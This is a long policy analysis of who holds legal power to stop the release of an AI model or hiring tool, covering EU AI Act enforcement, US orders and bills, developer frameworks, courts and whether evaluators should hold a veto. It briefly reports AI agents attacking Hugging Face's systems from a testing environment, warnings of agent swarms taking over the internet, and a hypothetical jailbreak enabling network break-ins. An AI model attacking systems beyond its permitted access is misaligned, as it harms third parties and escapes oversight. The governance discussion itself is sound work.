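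The supermarket could use the same approach before buying its hiring tool. For three months, the tool could score applications while recruiters made their decisions without seeing the scores. The supermarket could then check how the tool would have treated older applicants. The contract should state beforehand how large a difference would let the supermarket cancel without paying for the full licence. Acting on even a clear finding of bias will be much more expensive after the supermarket has paid for the software and reassigned its recruiters.

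## Who has the legal power to stop a release?

Amsterdam could abandon Smart Check on its own authority, but an outsider who finds a serious fault in a system has to persuade someone with legal power over it. The European Commission gained the power to act against general-purpose models in August 2026, but as far as is publicly known, it has only demanded information so far. In the United States, no federal law makes a model's release depend on a test. In both places, the developer makes the first decision about whether to release a model, and that is usually the only decision anyone makes.

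Suppose an independent evaluator tests a new model three weeks before its launch and finds a universal jailbreak that lets almost anyone use the model to break into corporate networks. The developer reads the report, decides its safeguards are good enough, and keeps the launch date.

### A dangerous model in the European Union

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models and for particular uses such as hiring. Developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale harms such as cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control. Most of these developers have signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary document that sets out one way to comply.

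The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test such a model, and to give them suitable access, information and time. A developer can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it has looked for a qualified evaluator and found none. The evaluators' verdict does not bind the developer. Signatories promise to release a model only if its risks are acceptable, but they judge this themselves and report their reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules. The developer in the example would have to take the jailbreak into account but could still release the model.

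The evaluator could then approach the AI Office. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes three channels the Office has opened. Anyone can complain about an AI system that the Office supervises, people who work with a developer can report violations as whistleblowers, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. None of these clearly covers an evaluator who has no ties to the developer and finds a problem in the model itself. The evaluator could probably use the first channel if the developer also sells the model as a chatbot.

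Another possibility is to convince the scientific panel, 60 independent experts whom the Commission appointed on June 1, 2026. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), a simple majority of the panel can send the AI Office a formal alert that a model poses a concrete risk across the EU. A third of the members can also ask the Commission to demand documents from a developer, but the AI Office may refuse. The Commission doesn't have to act on an alert either, because under the Act's text, reproduced by ai-act-law.eu, it "may" then use its powers.

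One of those powers is to test the model. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 92* says the AI Office may evaluate a model if documents don't show whether the developer complies, or if the office wants to investigate a systemic risk. It can appoint outside experts to run the evaluation. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the office demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's employees have. This is far more access than most outside evaluators have had. The Commission can also make the developer turn off its logging to keep the tests private.

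If the evaluation confirms the danger, the Commission can ask the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model, withdraw it or recall it. The European Commission's *Article 93* calls this a "request", but a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, which would be €1.2 billion for a company with a turnover of €40 billion. The developer can also offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

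None of this is likely to happen within three weeks. Before the Commission can impose a fine, it must give the developer at least 21 days to answer its preliminary findings, and an evaluation has to come before that. The July rules therefore let the Commission act faster by ordering urgent interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears at first sight to have broken the Act. An unrepaired jailbreak of this kind would probably qualify, since the Act requires developers to reduce systemic risks, but the developer could reply that it had taken every reasonable precaution. It might also challenge the order in court, arguing that Article 93 refers only to requests.

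| Step | Who decides | May, must or can only ask |
|---|---|---|
| Have outsiders test the model | A developer that signed the code | Must, with two exceptions |
| Judge whether the risk is acceptable | The developer | Must judge, and may release if satisfied |
| Report the jailbreak to the AI Office | The evaluator | Can only ask for action |
| Send a formal alert | The scientific panel | May |
| Evaluate the model | The AI Office | May |
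| Give access for that evaluation | The developer | Must, or risk a fine |
| Seek a restriction, withdrawal or recall | The Commission | May request it, with a fine for refusal |
| Keep the model off the market urgently | The Commission | May order it, if the Act appears to have been broken |

Only the developer has any duty in this sequence. The Commission could lawfully decide to do nothing even after receiving a sound report, a unanimous alert and a confirming test.

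### What the Commission has done with its powers

The European Commission calls its technical talks with developers the "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for cases where talks are not enough. Its AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after those powers took effect, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) reports that more than 30 companies received requests, and that these are a preliminary step before any formal investigation.

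The Commission's language sharpened in September, after the summer's incidents with AI agents. A spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said it could restrict, withdraw or recall models "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, disclosed requests covering security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office sent the requests because it found the documents OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient. By early December, the Commission had not announced a compulsory evaluation, a fine or a recall.

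Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents, probably because it applies to models a developer places on the EU market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a testing environment. The Act's preamble excludes models that a company uses only for internal processes, provided they are not essential to a product and do not affect people's rights. The Commission could argue that breaking into another organisation's systems does affect people's rights. If it loses that argument, its powers will be weakest during internal use, when several of the worst incidents have occurred.

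Staffing is the other constraint. The evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that recommended having at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A recall would almost certainly end in court, so the Commission would need people who could defend the technical evidence against a company with thousands of engineers.

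The Commission can hire outside experts, but most of the experienced ones have worked with the developers. The July rules require the Commission to consider an expert's contracts with any developer over at least the previous 12 months, along with shared staff, owners or resources. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all have current agreements with OpenAI, though the rules don't automatically exclude them for that. A developer may object to an expert but cannot choose another. If the Commission excluded everyone with a recent agreement, very few people who have tested a frontier model would be left.

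### A biased hiring tool in the European Union

The workers' group whose paired applications revealed age bias would follow a different route, because the AI Act classes software for hiring and for deciding on welfare benefits as high-risk. Sellers of such systems will have to manage risks, check their data and allow for human oversight. *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the July 2026 amendment postponed these duties by 16 months, to December 2, 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, they begin on August 2, 2028.

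Even then, no outsider will have to approve the hiring tool before it goes on sale, because companies that sell hiring or welfare systems check their own compliance. Notified bodies are organisations that governments authorise to certify products, and the Act relies on them mainly for regulated products and some biometric systems. A notified body that examines a medical AI device must refuse a certificate if the device falls short, and can suspend or withdraw one later.

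After launch, national market surveillance authorities are responsible for stopping a bad system. These agencies also take unsafe toys and appliances off the market. The AI Office would take over for most systems whose seller also made the underlying model, though CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* lists exceptions, including some high-risk uses and AI in courts and law enforcement. The supermarket's tool runs on another company's model, so the national authority would remain responsible for it.

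The Act requires national authorities to act when an AI system appears dangerous, but the AI Office has no equivalent duty for general-purpose models. An authority with sufficient reason to think a system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights must evaluate it. If the system breaks the rules, the authority must require the seller to correct, withdraw or recall it. If the seller doesn't act, the authority must take measures itself, such as banning the system from the national market.

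Under the amended Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to think that somebody has infringed the Act may complain. The authority must take the complaint into account, but it still decides whether it has sufficient reason to open a case. The workers' group would also struggle to name an infringement before December 2027, because most of the relevant duties will not have started.

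Some countries may not be ready even then. Member states had until August 2025 to tell the Commission about their single contact points for market surveillance, but only eight of the 27 had done so by March 2026, according to a European Parliament briefing cited in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026).

### Voluntary testing in the United States

An American evaluator could report the jailbreak to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models by agreement with their developers. CAISI could try to reproduce the attack and warn the developer and other agencies, but it cannot delay the launch.

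President Trump created a second voluntary route on June 2, 2026, with *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026). The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their hacking ability. A developer can ask whether its model qualifies, and can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. A developer that offered only two days would still comply. The order also states that nothing in this part of it authorises a compulsory licence or approval before release.

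The order's definition would cover the jailbreak in the example, which concerns hacking, but not a finding about biological weapons, mental health or hiring, however serious. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported in August that officials had finished the detailed framework. The White House still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not find out what the government had agreed to do when a test went badly.

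The American government can still stop a model with laws written for other purposes, as it did ten days after the order, when it used export controls against Anthropic. But these laws don't specify what evidence from an evaluator would justify a ban, or what would lift a ban on a developer's model.

### The federal bills

Two proposals in Congress would make testing regular. The FRONTIER AI Act, introduced in July 2026, would require very large frontier developers to be assessed every six months by an independent verification organisation (IVO) licensed through the Department of Commerce. The Great American AI Act, a draft that a Republican and a Democratic representative released in June, also provides for assessments twice a year, by IVOs that CAISI would license. Both proposals deal only with catastrophic risks.

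Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares the Great American AI Act with plans from Anthropic and OpenAI. Fathom has a stake in the debate because it has spent two years promoting independent verification organizations (IVOs), but its comparison shows how much the plans differ on the power to stop a model.

| Proposal | Who would choose or license the evaluator | Who could stop the model |
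|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (draft) | CAISI would license IVOs | A court, if the federal attorney general or one from a participating state asked for an injunction |
| Anthropic's framework | A licensing system, with pooled funding and safeguards against shopping for lenient evaluators | The government, after an outside assessment found unacceptable risk |
| OpenAI's blueprint | The developer would hire its own auditor | Nobody new, because the government would only advise |

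Under the Great American AI Act, an IVO that confirmed the jailbreak would notify the attorneys general, who could then ask a judge to stop the release or seek penalties, depending on the problem. Going through a judge gives the developer a chance to defend itself before anyone blocks its product, and it prevents a single official from banning a model for political reasons. But an attorney general may decide not to sue, and the judge has to understand the evidence quickly. Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft would also protect IVOs from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. An IVO could then publish bad news without fear of being sued by the developer, but the same protection would cover an IVO that had carelessly missed the jailbreak.

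Anthropic has also proposed a draft bill to Congress. In the version Kalkar and colleagues describe, the government would act only if an evaluation found that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage.

A high threshold makes sense for a power as drastic as banning a product, but evaluators don't measure deaths or dollars. The evaluator in the example could show that the model broke into 14 of 20 test networks. Somebody would then have to estimate how many criminals would use the jailbreak, which real networks they would attack and how much damage they would do before anyone stopped them. One competent analyst could easily put the total at $100 million and another at $10 billion. The requirement that harm be "imminent" would add a dispute over timing, and the developer would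 have every reason to contest each estimate.

The threshold also depends on the kind of harm. A faulty sepsis alert in hundreds of hospitals might contribute to far more than 50 deaths without involving a weapon, a cyberattack or a loss of control. Kalkar and colleagues' objection to focusing on catastrophes is therefore stronger if the bill becomes the country's main law on AI evaluation than if it only adds an emergency power to existing laws on medical devices, discrimination and consumer protection.

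### Who decides inside the companies

No American law prevents a release, so the developer's own rules matter most. Anthropic's 2024 scaling policy gave the final decision to the company's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer. They had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group with no financial stake in Anthropic that elects some of its directors. Anthropic had to seek outside experts' opinions but could overrule them. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation and the company's leadership decides. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework leaves the decision to the company's governance bodies.

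None of the three is bound by an outsider's finding. OpenAI comes closest to having a check that its executives do not control. When it restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the board's Safety and Security Committee could halt a release even if the model had met the company's own safety thresholds. Transluce can take disputes about its work inside OpenAI to this committee. An evaluator's warning could therefore reach the committee even if executives would rather ignore it, but the committee would not have to act on it.

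Companies have also become less willing to promise to stop. Anthropic's first scaling policy, in 2023, committed it to pause training or delay a release if it could not meet the safety standards that a model's abilities required. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. That may be true, but the old promise gave evaluators something definite to test, because a finding that the safeguards fell short would have implied that Anthropic had to stop.

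California law now gives such promises some legal force. SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. An evaluator who found that a developer had broken its framework could take the evidence to the attorney general. The law doesn't say how strict a framework must be, though, so a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less.

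### Who can start a procedure

Most of these procedures begin only when an official or a company chooses to start them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (Gaikwad, Aragula and colleagues, 2026) helps show what this means for the people affected. Its title uses the Sanskrit terms that the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen used to distinguish formal rules and institutions (*niti*) from what they deliver to people (*nyaya*). The paper asks four questions of any law or policy: who is affected, what harm is tracked, where a person can complain, and who has the authority to correct the problem. A policy that answers only the first two helps the government see what is happening but gives an affected person no way to complain or get the problem corrected.

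The paper also separates an agency's duty from a right that a person can enforce. North Carolina's framework for its own AI systems directs state agencies to notify people whom AI may affect, but states that it creates no enforceable right. A welfare claimant who never received a notice could point out the agency's failure but could not use the framework to force the agency to comply. Federal policy has a similar gap. In 2024 the government told its agencies to offer notice, an opt-out, human review and appeal. The 2025 replacement kept appeal and human oversight but dropped notice and the opt-out, so people may not know that AI played a role in a decision they could appeal.

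Gaikwad and colleagues read 49 policy documents from 19 states and interviewed nine members of North Carolina's AI council. They warn that public inventories and plans may win people's trust before anyone can challenge a decision, a risk they call "legitimacy before protection". They present this as a hypothesis to test, and interviews with council members can't show whether residents' trust has changed. North Carolina's 2026 plan assigns officials and dates to the missing protections, so the state may yet put them in place.

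Their distinction works well outside North Carolina too.

| Who wants action | What they can start | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| An applicant rejected by a hiring tool in the EU | A complaint to the national market surveillance authority | The authority takes the complaint into account |
| A company that built the tool on a general-purpose model | A complaint to the Commission about the model's developer | If the complaint leads to formal proceedings, the Commission hears the company before closing them |
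| The evaluator who found the jailbreak, in the United States | A report to the developer or CAISI | Nothing |
| An older applicant rejected by the tool in the United States | A charge of age discrimination, and then a lawsuit | A court rules on the claim, unless the parties settle |

The company in the second row has a stronger position than the applicant in the first. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) gives it a dedicated way to complain, and the July rules let it present its arguments before the Commission closes the file. The applicant has no comparable right to a hearing under the AI Act.

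European data protection law gives the applicant more power. It generally forbids companies from making fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and where it allows exceptions, the person can usually demand a human review. The supermarket decided that nobody would look at applications in the bottom half of the ranking, which is very close to what the law restricts. An applicant can rely on the law now, without waiting for December 2027 or proving that the tool is biased. A successful claim might force the supermarket to put a recruiter back in the process, but it wouldn't take the tool off the market.

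### What courts can do after release

An evaluator who finds a jailbreak probably could not sue in an American federal court, because they would have to show how the model had harmed them. A company could sue if criminals used the model to break into its network, but by then the model would already be in use. Courts can award damages, order a company to stop a practice, and make it hand over internal documents, which may include test results that no outside evaluator saw.

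*Mobley v. Workday*, a case about age bias in hiring software, shows how slowly such a lawsuit can move. Derek Mobley, who is over 40, sued the software company Workday in 2023 after employers that used its screening tools rejected him for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 a federal judge in California let the case proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent, and in 2025 the judge allowed other applicants over 40 to join. Workday denies discriminating, and neither ruling decided whether its software was biased. American courts also disagree about whether rejected applicants can bring an age claim without showing that the employer meant to discriminate, so the paired applications from the workers' group might be enough evidence in only some states.

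The theory that the software company can be liable matters for deployment because a judgment against the seller could change the product for all its customers. If only employers were liable, each would have to be sued separately, and the tool would stay on sale to everyone else.

Many cases end before a court decides anything about the product. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss most of the claims, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026. A settlement can compensate a family and may persuade a company to change, but it leaves no ruling that another family could use to keep a similar chatbot off the market.

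Regulators can sometimes get a ban through the courts under ordinary consumer law, without a law on AI or a licensed evaluator. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid used facial recognition to look for shoplifters, and the system repeatedly flagged innocent customers. The Federal Trade Commission accused the company of failing to take reasonable precautions, including checking the system's accuracy before using it. In a settlement announced in December 2023, Rite Aid agreed not to use facial recognition for security for five years and to delete the photographs and the algorithms built from them. But the order applied only to Rite Aid, and it came after the company had used the technology in hundreds of shops for about eight years.

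## Should outside evaluators be able to veto a release?

An evaluator with a veto could stop a release even if the developer and the government wanted it to go ahead. Hardly anyone proposes giving private evaluators that much power. Most people who want binding checks want an official to decide, using the evaluator's evidence. That seems right, but an evaluator could still be allowed to delay a release while the official decides.

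### The case for a veto

Julie Andersen Hill, a law school dean at the University of Wyoming who studies bank regulation, said that anyone who really believes AI could destroy society must want an independent supervisor with the power to halt it, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC report. The heads of AI companies describe dangers on a very large scale. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) warned that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

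Companies also make money from releases. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom, and points out that Amodei's own company, Anthropic, is winning the race. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and boasting of a potential market of $30 trillion. Even if its leaders are sincere, they could be too quick to accept a reassuring reading of an ambiguous test result in the week before a launch.

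A company can ignore outside evaluators' advice. Albert Ziegler leads a team at the cybersecurity company XBOW that tests unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and others. He told CNBC that evaluators can make sure a company knows about a risk before it releases a model, but have no veto. The Frontier Model Forum also lets developers judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Most serious findings about frontier models have had no specific public response. Deborah Raji, who repeated the *Gender Shades* audit, calls an audit without consequences "audit washing".

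These are good reasons for someone outside the company to be able to stop a release, but that person does not have to be the evaluator. Raji wants a body independent of the companies to decide which evaluators are qualified, what they may examine and who must receive their findings.

### The case against

Many tests are not good enough to decide whether a product should be released. Huo (2026) reported for NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that people had many questions about the state of the science. Ziegler says a major risk may appear only under a combination of conditions that evaluators never tried. Hill adds that bank examiners work from detailed rules, while no rules define what a frontier developer must not do or what should follow from a serious finding.

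Amodei used to make a similar argument. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* explains that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew what form the risks would take, so a binding law might have created pointless work and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures. Amodei now thinks that four risks are clear enough for compulsory testing: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The case for compulsory testing is most convincing for cyberattacks, because an evaluator can demonstrate a working attack. It is less convincing for loss of control, where researchers still disagree about what to measure. But poor tests are also a reason to distrust a developer that uses them to declare its own model safe.

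Evaluators are also unelected. Kalkar and colleagues argue that independent verification organisations (IVOs) should not decide which risks justify government intervention, partly because a group with a shared ideology might dominate the field. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for close ties to effective altruism, a movement in which many people give high priority to preventing an AI catastrophe.

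Even public officials face this complaint. In testimony to Congress on bank supervision, Tahyar (2025) said that examiners once did mainly quantitative work but now judge matters like the quality of a bank's management. Tahyar argued that this greater discretion requires more accountability, but that supervision has become less transparent.

Supporters of a veto can point to surveys cited by Kalkar and colleagues, in which 56% of Americans said they would trust independent experts to develop safeguards for AI and 86% favoured compulsory independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But trusting experts to write standards is different from letting METR or SecureBio ban a product. It would be better to divide the work. An evaluator can establish that a jailbreak works on 14 of 20 test networks, and an official who answers to elected politicians can decide whether the public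 should accept that risk.

Delay can also hurt people. Amodei writes that a drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through American or European regulation, partly because regulators assume that most candidates will fail. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Strict time limits would deal with much of this problem. *Check Before Launch*, a case for compulsory testing from the think tank Third Way, says decisions to block a model should be temporary and reversible wherever possible. Testing a jailbreak also takes days or weeks, whereas a drug trial may have to follow patients for years.

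Large companies may benefit from a veto because they can afford the process. Hill makes this point about banks, where constant supervision is expensive and can keep smaller competitors out. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of using Amodei's proposal to lock in its dominance. The proposal would cover only models trained with more than a set amount of computing power, and Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies away from the frontier. That would protect a start-up that builds on someone else's model, but not one trying to compete with Anthropic directly. A levy with lower fees for small companies would help the direct competitor more.

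Finally, rivals may release an equally dangerous model anyway. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, opposes a halt to AI development as infeasible and says authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he supports holding back one model until its developer repairs it, which is much less drastic. This objection is stronger when the same danger is already available elsewhere, as Anthropic said it was when the government's order took Fable 5 offline. A regulator should consider what a release adds to what people can already do, and apply the same rule to every company whose model has the same flaw. It still could not recall a foreign model that people had downloaded.

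A veto might also leave evaluators with less information. Ziegler says that early access has not harmed XBOW's independence because developers want to know where the problems are. Developers would have less reason to invite an evaluator in if one bad result could cancel a launch. A veto would therefore work only if the law also required developers to give evaluators access.

### What each kind of mistake costs

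An imperfect test will miss some flawed releases and flag some sound ones, and the right veto rule depends on how much harm each error does. Suppose developers propose 1,000 releases, of which 50 have a serious flaw. The test catches 80% of the flawed releases and wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones.

| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seriously flawed | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
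| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

An evaluator who vetoed every flagged release would block 95 sound products to stop 40 flawed ones. This may still be worthwhile. Count the cost of blocking one sound release as 1, and call the harm from one flawed release *H*. Blocking the flagged releases is better than letting them all through if:

40*H* > 95, so *H* > 2.4

A veto is therefore better than ignoring the test if releasing a flawed system does more than about two and a half times as much damage as blocking a sound one.

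If a developer bears the whole cost of delay but expects to pay for only a tenth of the harm, it will hold back a flagged release only when the total harm exceeds about 24. For harm between 2.4 and 24, it would release a model that it would have held back if it had to pay for all the damage. The profit motive can lead to this decision even if no one at the company is reckless.

A second test can prevent many of the mistakes. Suppose a different evaluator retests the 135 flagged releases with equal accuracy and makes its errors independently. On average, it will flag 32 of the 40 flawed releases again, but only 9.5 of the 95 sound ones. The next table compares the total cost of four rules, excluding the cost of the second test.

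| Harm from one flawed release (*H*) | Release everything | Block after one flag | Block only after two flags | Block everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 105 | **27.5** | 950 |
| 5 | 250 | 145 | **99.5** | 950 |
| 20 | 1,000 | **295** | 369.5 | 950 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 1,095 | 1,809.5 | **950** |

Requiring two flags to block a release does the least harm overall when releasing a flawed system is moderately harmful, up to about 11 times as harmful as wrongly blocking a release. Above that, it is better to block after the first flag. Above about 86 times, it is better to block even the releases that pass, because 10 of the 865 cleared releases are flawed. Blocking everything would be absurd as a permanent policy, but at that level of harm society needs a better test before it allows any release.

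These results depend on how common serious flaws are. If 5 of the 1,000 releases were flawed, the same test would flag about 104, of which 4 would be flawed. Blocking after one flag would then make sense only if the harm were above about 25. The second flag would be weaker evidence than the table suggests if the two evaluators tended to make the same mistakes.

A flaw can do more harm when a release is harder to reverse. Suppose a flaw does 2 units of damage for every week the model is in use. If the developer runs the model on its own computers and can find the flaw and switch the model off within two weeks, the total is 4, and a retest is the best response to a flag. If the developer publishes the model's weights and people keep using their copies for a year, the total is 104. That justifies a much stricter rule, even though the flaw and the test result are the same.

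A block can also be reversed. The government issued its order against Fable 5 on June 12, 2026. On July 1, Crosman (2026) reported in *Anthropic is restoring Fable 5, but questions linger* that the model was returning with more safeguards, including one that passed requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, if they triggered security controls. A mistaken block of less than three weeks does far less harm than a mistaken permanent ban, so a regulator can reasonably impose a short block on weaker evidence.

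### Who decides in other industries

The Belfer Center study of outside findings also compares AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that AI needs similar formal procedures for giving evaluators access, responding to their findings, fixing problems, checking the repairs and following up. In most of these industries, one organisation does the testing and another makes the decision.

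| Industry | Who tests or inspects | Who can block |
|---|---|---|
| Drugs (US) | The manufacturer, in trials under government rules | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) |
| Aircraft (US) | The manufacturer, including employees who act for the regulator | The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) |
| Nuclear power (US) | The operator, and government inspectors who work at the plant | The Nuclear Regulatory Commission |
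| Company accounts (US) | A private auditor | The Securities and Exchange Commission, which normally rejects accounts that fail the audit |
| Meat (US) | Government inspectors in the slaughterhouse | The inspectors, who can stop the production line |
| Riskier medical devices (EU) | The manufacturer and a private notified body | The notified body before sale, and national authorities afterwards |

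People who want compulsory AI testing usually compare it to drug testing. Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* points out that drug companies run their own clinical trials, but within a framework set by the FDA. The article warns that enforcement will be weak if everyone capable of auditing an AI system works for the companies. An official with the power to block a model therefore needs staff who can tell a good evaluation from a bad one.

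Amodei prefers the comparison with aircraft, and wants the government to be able to block or reverse a release after an outside assessment. The Boeing 737 MAX shows that a regulator with this power can still fail. Boeing employees acting for the FAA did much of the certification work on the model. Two of the planes then crashed, killing 346 people. The FAA grounded the model in March 2019 and kept it out of service for 20 months. The power to block the plane was useful after the crashes, but before them the FAA had relied too much on Boeing's account of the risk.

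Europe's system for regulating medical devices comes closest to giving private evaluators a veto. These evaluators, called notified bodies, can keep a device off the market by refusing to certify it, but the manufacturer chooses and pays the one that evaluates its device. The German notified body TÜV Rheinland certified the French company PIP, which for years secretly filled breast implants with industrial silicone. A veto doesn't protect anyone if the evaluator misses the problem, and it gives companies more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

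Meat inspectors can stop a production line at once because they look for fairly specific faults, such as visible contamination, and the line can restart the same day. AI evaluators could have a similarly narrow power to delay a release, for example if they certified that the developer had replaced the tested version or refused to provide records the law required. Certifying this would require much less judgement than finding that a model was too dangerous.

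### Evaluators and bank supervisors

Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators cites bank supervisors as a precedent. The comparison works well for access, because government examiners at large banks work inside the building, use internal systems and talk to staff, much as METR does at Anthropic.

The evaluators in Amodei's plan have much less power than bank supervisors. Hill explains that bank supervisors can order a bank to stop a line of business, limit its growth, force changes in management and, in extreme cases, close it. The evaluators can investigate and report, but cannot stop a company from training or releasing a model. If the company also chooses them, controls what they see and can ignore their conclusions, Hill thinks they look more like an internal compliance department. Bank supervisors answer to a public agency, and a bank cannot replace them with a different team.

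Three months before proposing embedded evaluators, Amodei had also called for the government to have the power to block models. The two ideas could work together if embedded evaluators had to send serious findings to the authority with that power. Without that requirement, an evaluator might discover a danger during training that the authority would learn about only when someone tested the finished model.

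Bank supervisors usually start with a "matter requiring attention", a notice telling the bank to fix a problem before it grows, rather than with a closure. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Bank Exam Changes Leave Some Risks Unwatched, Critics Say* describes a proposal by two American regulators to limit these notices to breaches of banking law and material financial risks. Critics fear that examiners would then overlook serious problems that don't affect a bank's profits, such as weak controls on money laundering. An AI law could create the same problem by letting evaluators raise only catastrophic risks. Hill also acknowledges that bank supervisors have failed to prevent major collapses, and that after a crisis critics often accuse them of being too close to the banks.

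### Between advice and a veto

An evaluator could have the power to start a process that the developer cannot ignore. Take the universal jailbreak that an evaluator finds three weeks before a launch. The following timetable is only an illustration, but the whole process would fit into those three weeks:

1. The evaluator sends the developer and a regulator enough evidence to reproduce the attack.
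2. The developer has seven days to fix the problem or explain in writing why the release would still be acceptable.
3. The evaluator has five days to retest the repaired version or answer the explanation.
4. If they still disagree, the regulator has nine days to allow the release, attach conditions or block it for a fixed period, and must publish its reasons.

The law also has to settle whether a release can go ahead if the regulator misses its deadline. In the United States, a company can usually begin testing a new drug on people 30 days after it applies, unless the FDA objects, but it cannot sell the drug until the FDA approves it. An AI law could similarly allow a release by default if the developer can switch the model off, and block it by default if the developer plans to publish the model's weights.

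A regulator should make the final decision partly because an evaluator with a veto would have a reason to be too cautious. The mistake would be public if it cleared a model that later helped criminals attack a hospital, but few people would find out what they had missed if it blocked a sound model. Regulators feel the same pressure, but they can be required to consider the benefits of a release, and courts can review their decisions. They may also know things the evaluator doesn't. Third Way wants intelligence agencies to take part because classified information may affect whether a model is safe to release.

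Third Way says it doesn't want to give the government a standing veto, because the government effectively has one already. The order against Fable 5 supports this view. A published procedure with time limits could therefore restrain the government as well as developers.

Staged release offers a middle option between full release and a ban in some disagreements. The developer offers the model to a small group first and expands access if nothing serious goes wrong. If a flaw appears once in 10,000 uses, an initial million uses would produce about 100 cases, far more than most evaluators could find by testing. This approach suits a hiring tool or a customer-service chatbot whose mistakes someone can correct, but not a model that might help a user make a biological weapon, because one case could be a disaster.

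An evaluator also needs to be able to report "insufficient evidence", as Kalkar and colleagues propose for IVOs. What happens to the release should depend on why the evidence is insufficient. If the developer withheld records, the release should wait until it provides them. If no reliable test exists, the developer can't quickly fix that, so the regulator has to decide how much uncertainty to accept. Treating every inconclusive result as a failure would let evaluators block a product just by asking for more research.

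Binding arbitration could settle narrow disputes, such as whether a jailbreak worked or whether an evaluator had enough access. An arbitrator with technical expertise could probably answer those questions faster than a court. But arbitrators, like evaluators, are not elected, so they should not decide how much risk the public must accept.

### Whether affected people can refuse a system

People may object to a system even when it works as intended. Members of Amsterdam's Participation Council disliked the idea of calculating how suspicious welfare applicants looked, and better accuracy would not have changed that. Risk evaluations have no obvious place for such an objection. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that badly designed assessment can neglect the harms that most affect people. The power to block models that Amodei proposes would not cover hiring or welfare.

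People have the strongest claim to refuse a system when an institution uses it on them and they cannot avoid it. A teacher in Hawaiʻi who dislikes a chatbot's lesson plans can stop using it, but a welfare applicant who asks to opt out of a fraud check may lose the benefit or attract more suspicion. An individual right to refuse would therefore offer the applicant little protection. A group could decide together whether to refuse, but it should be able to refuse only the system's use on its own members. Welfare recipients in Amsterdam, for example, have a good argument for refusing Smart Check there but a much weaker one for stopping another city from trying it.

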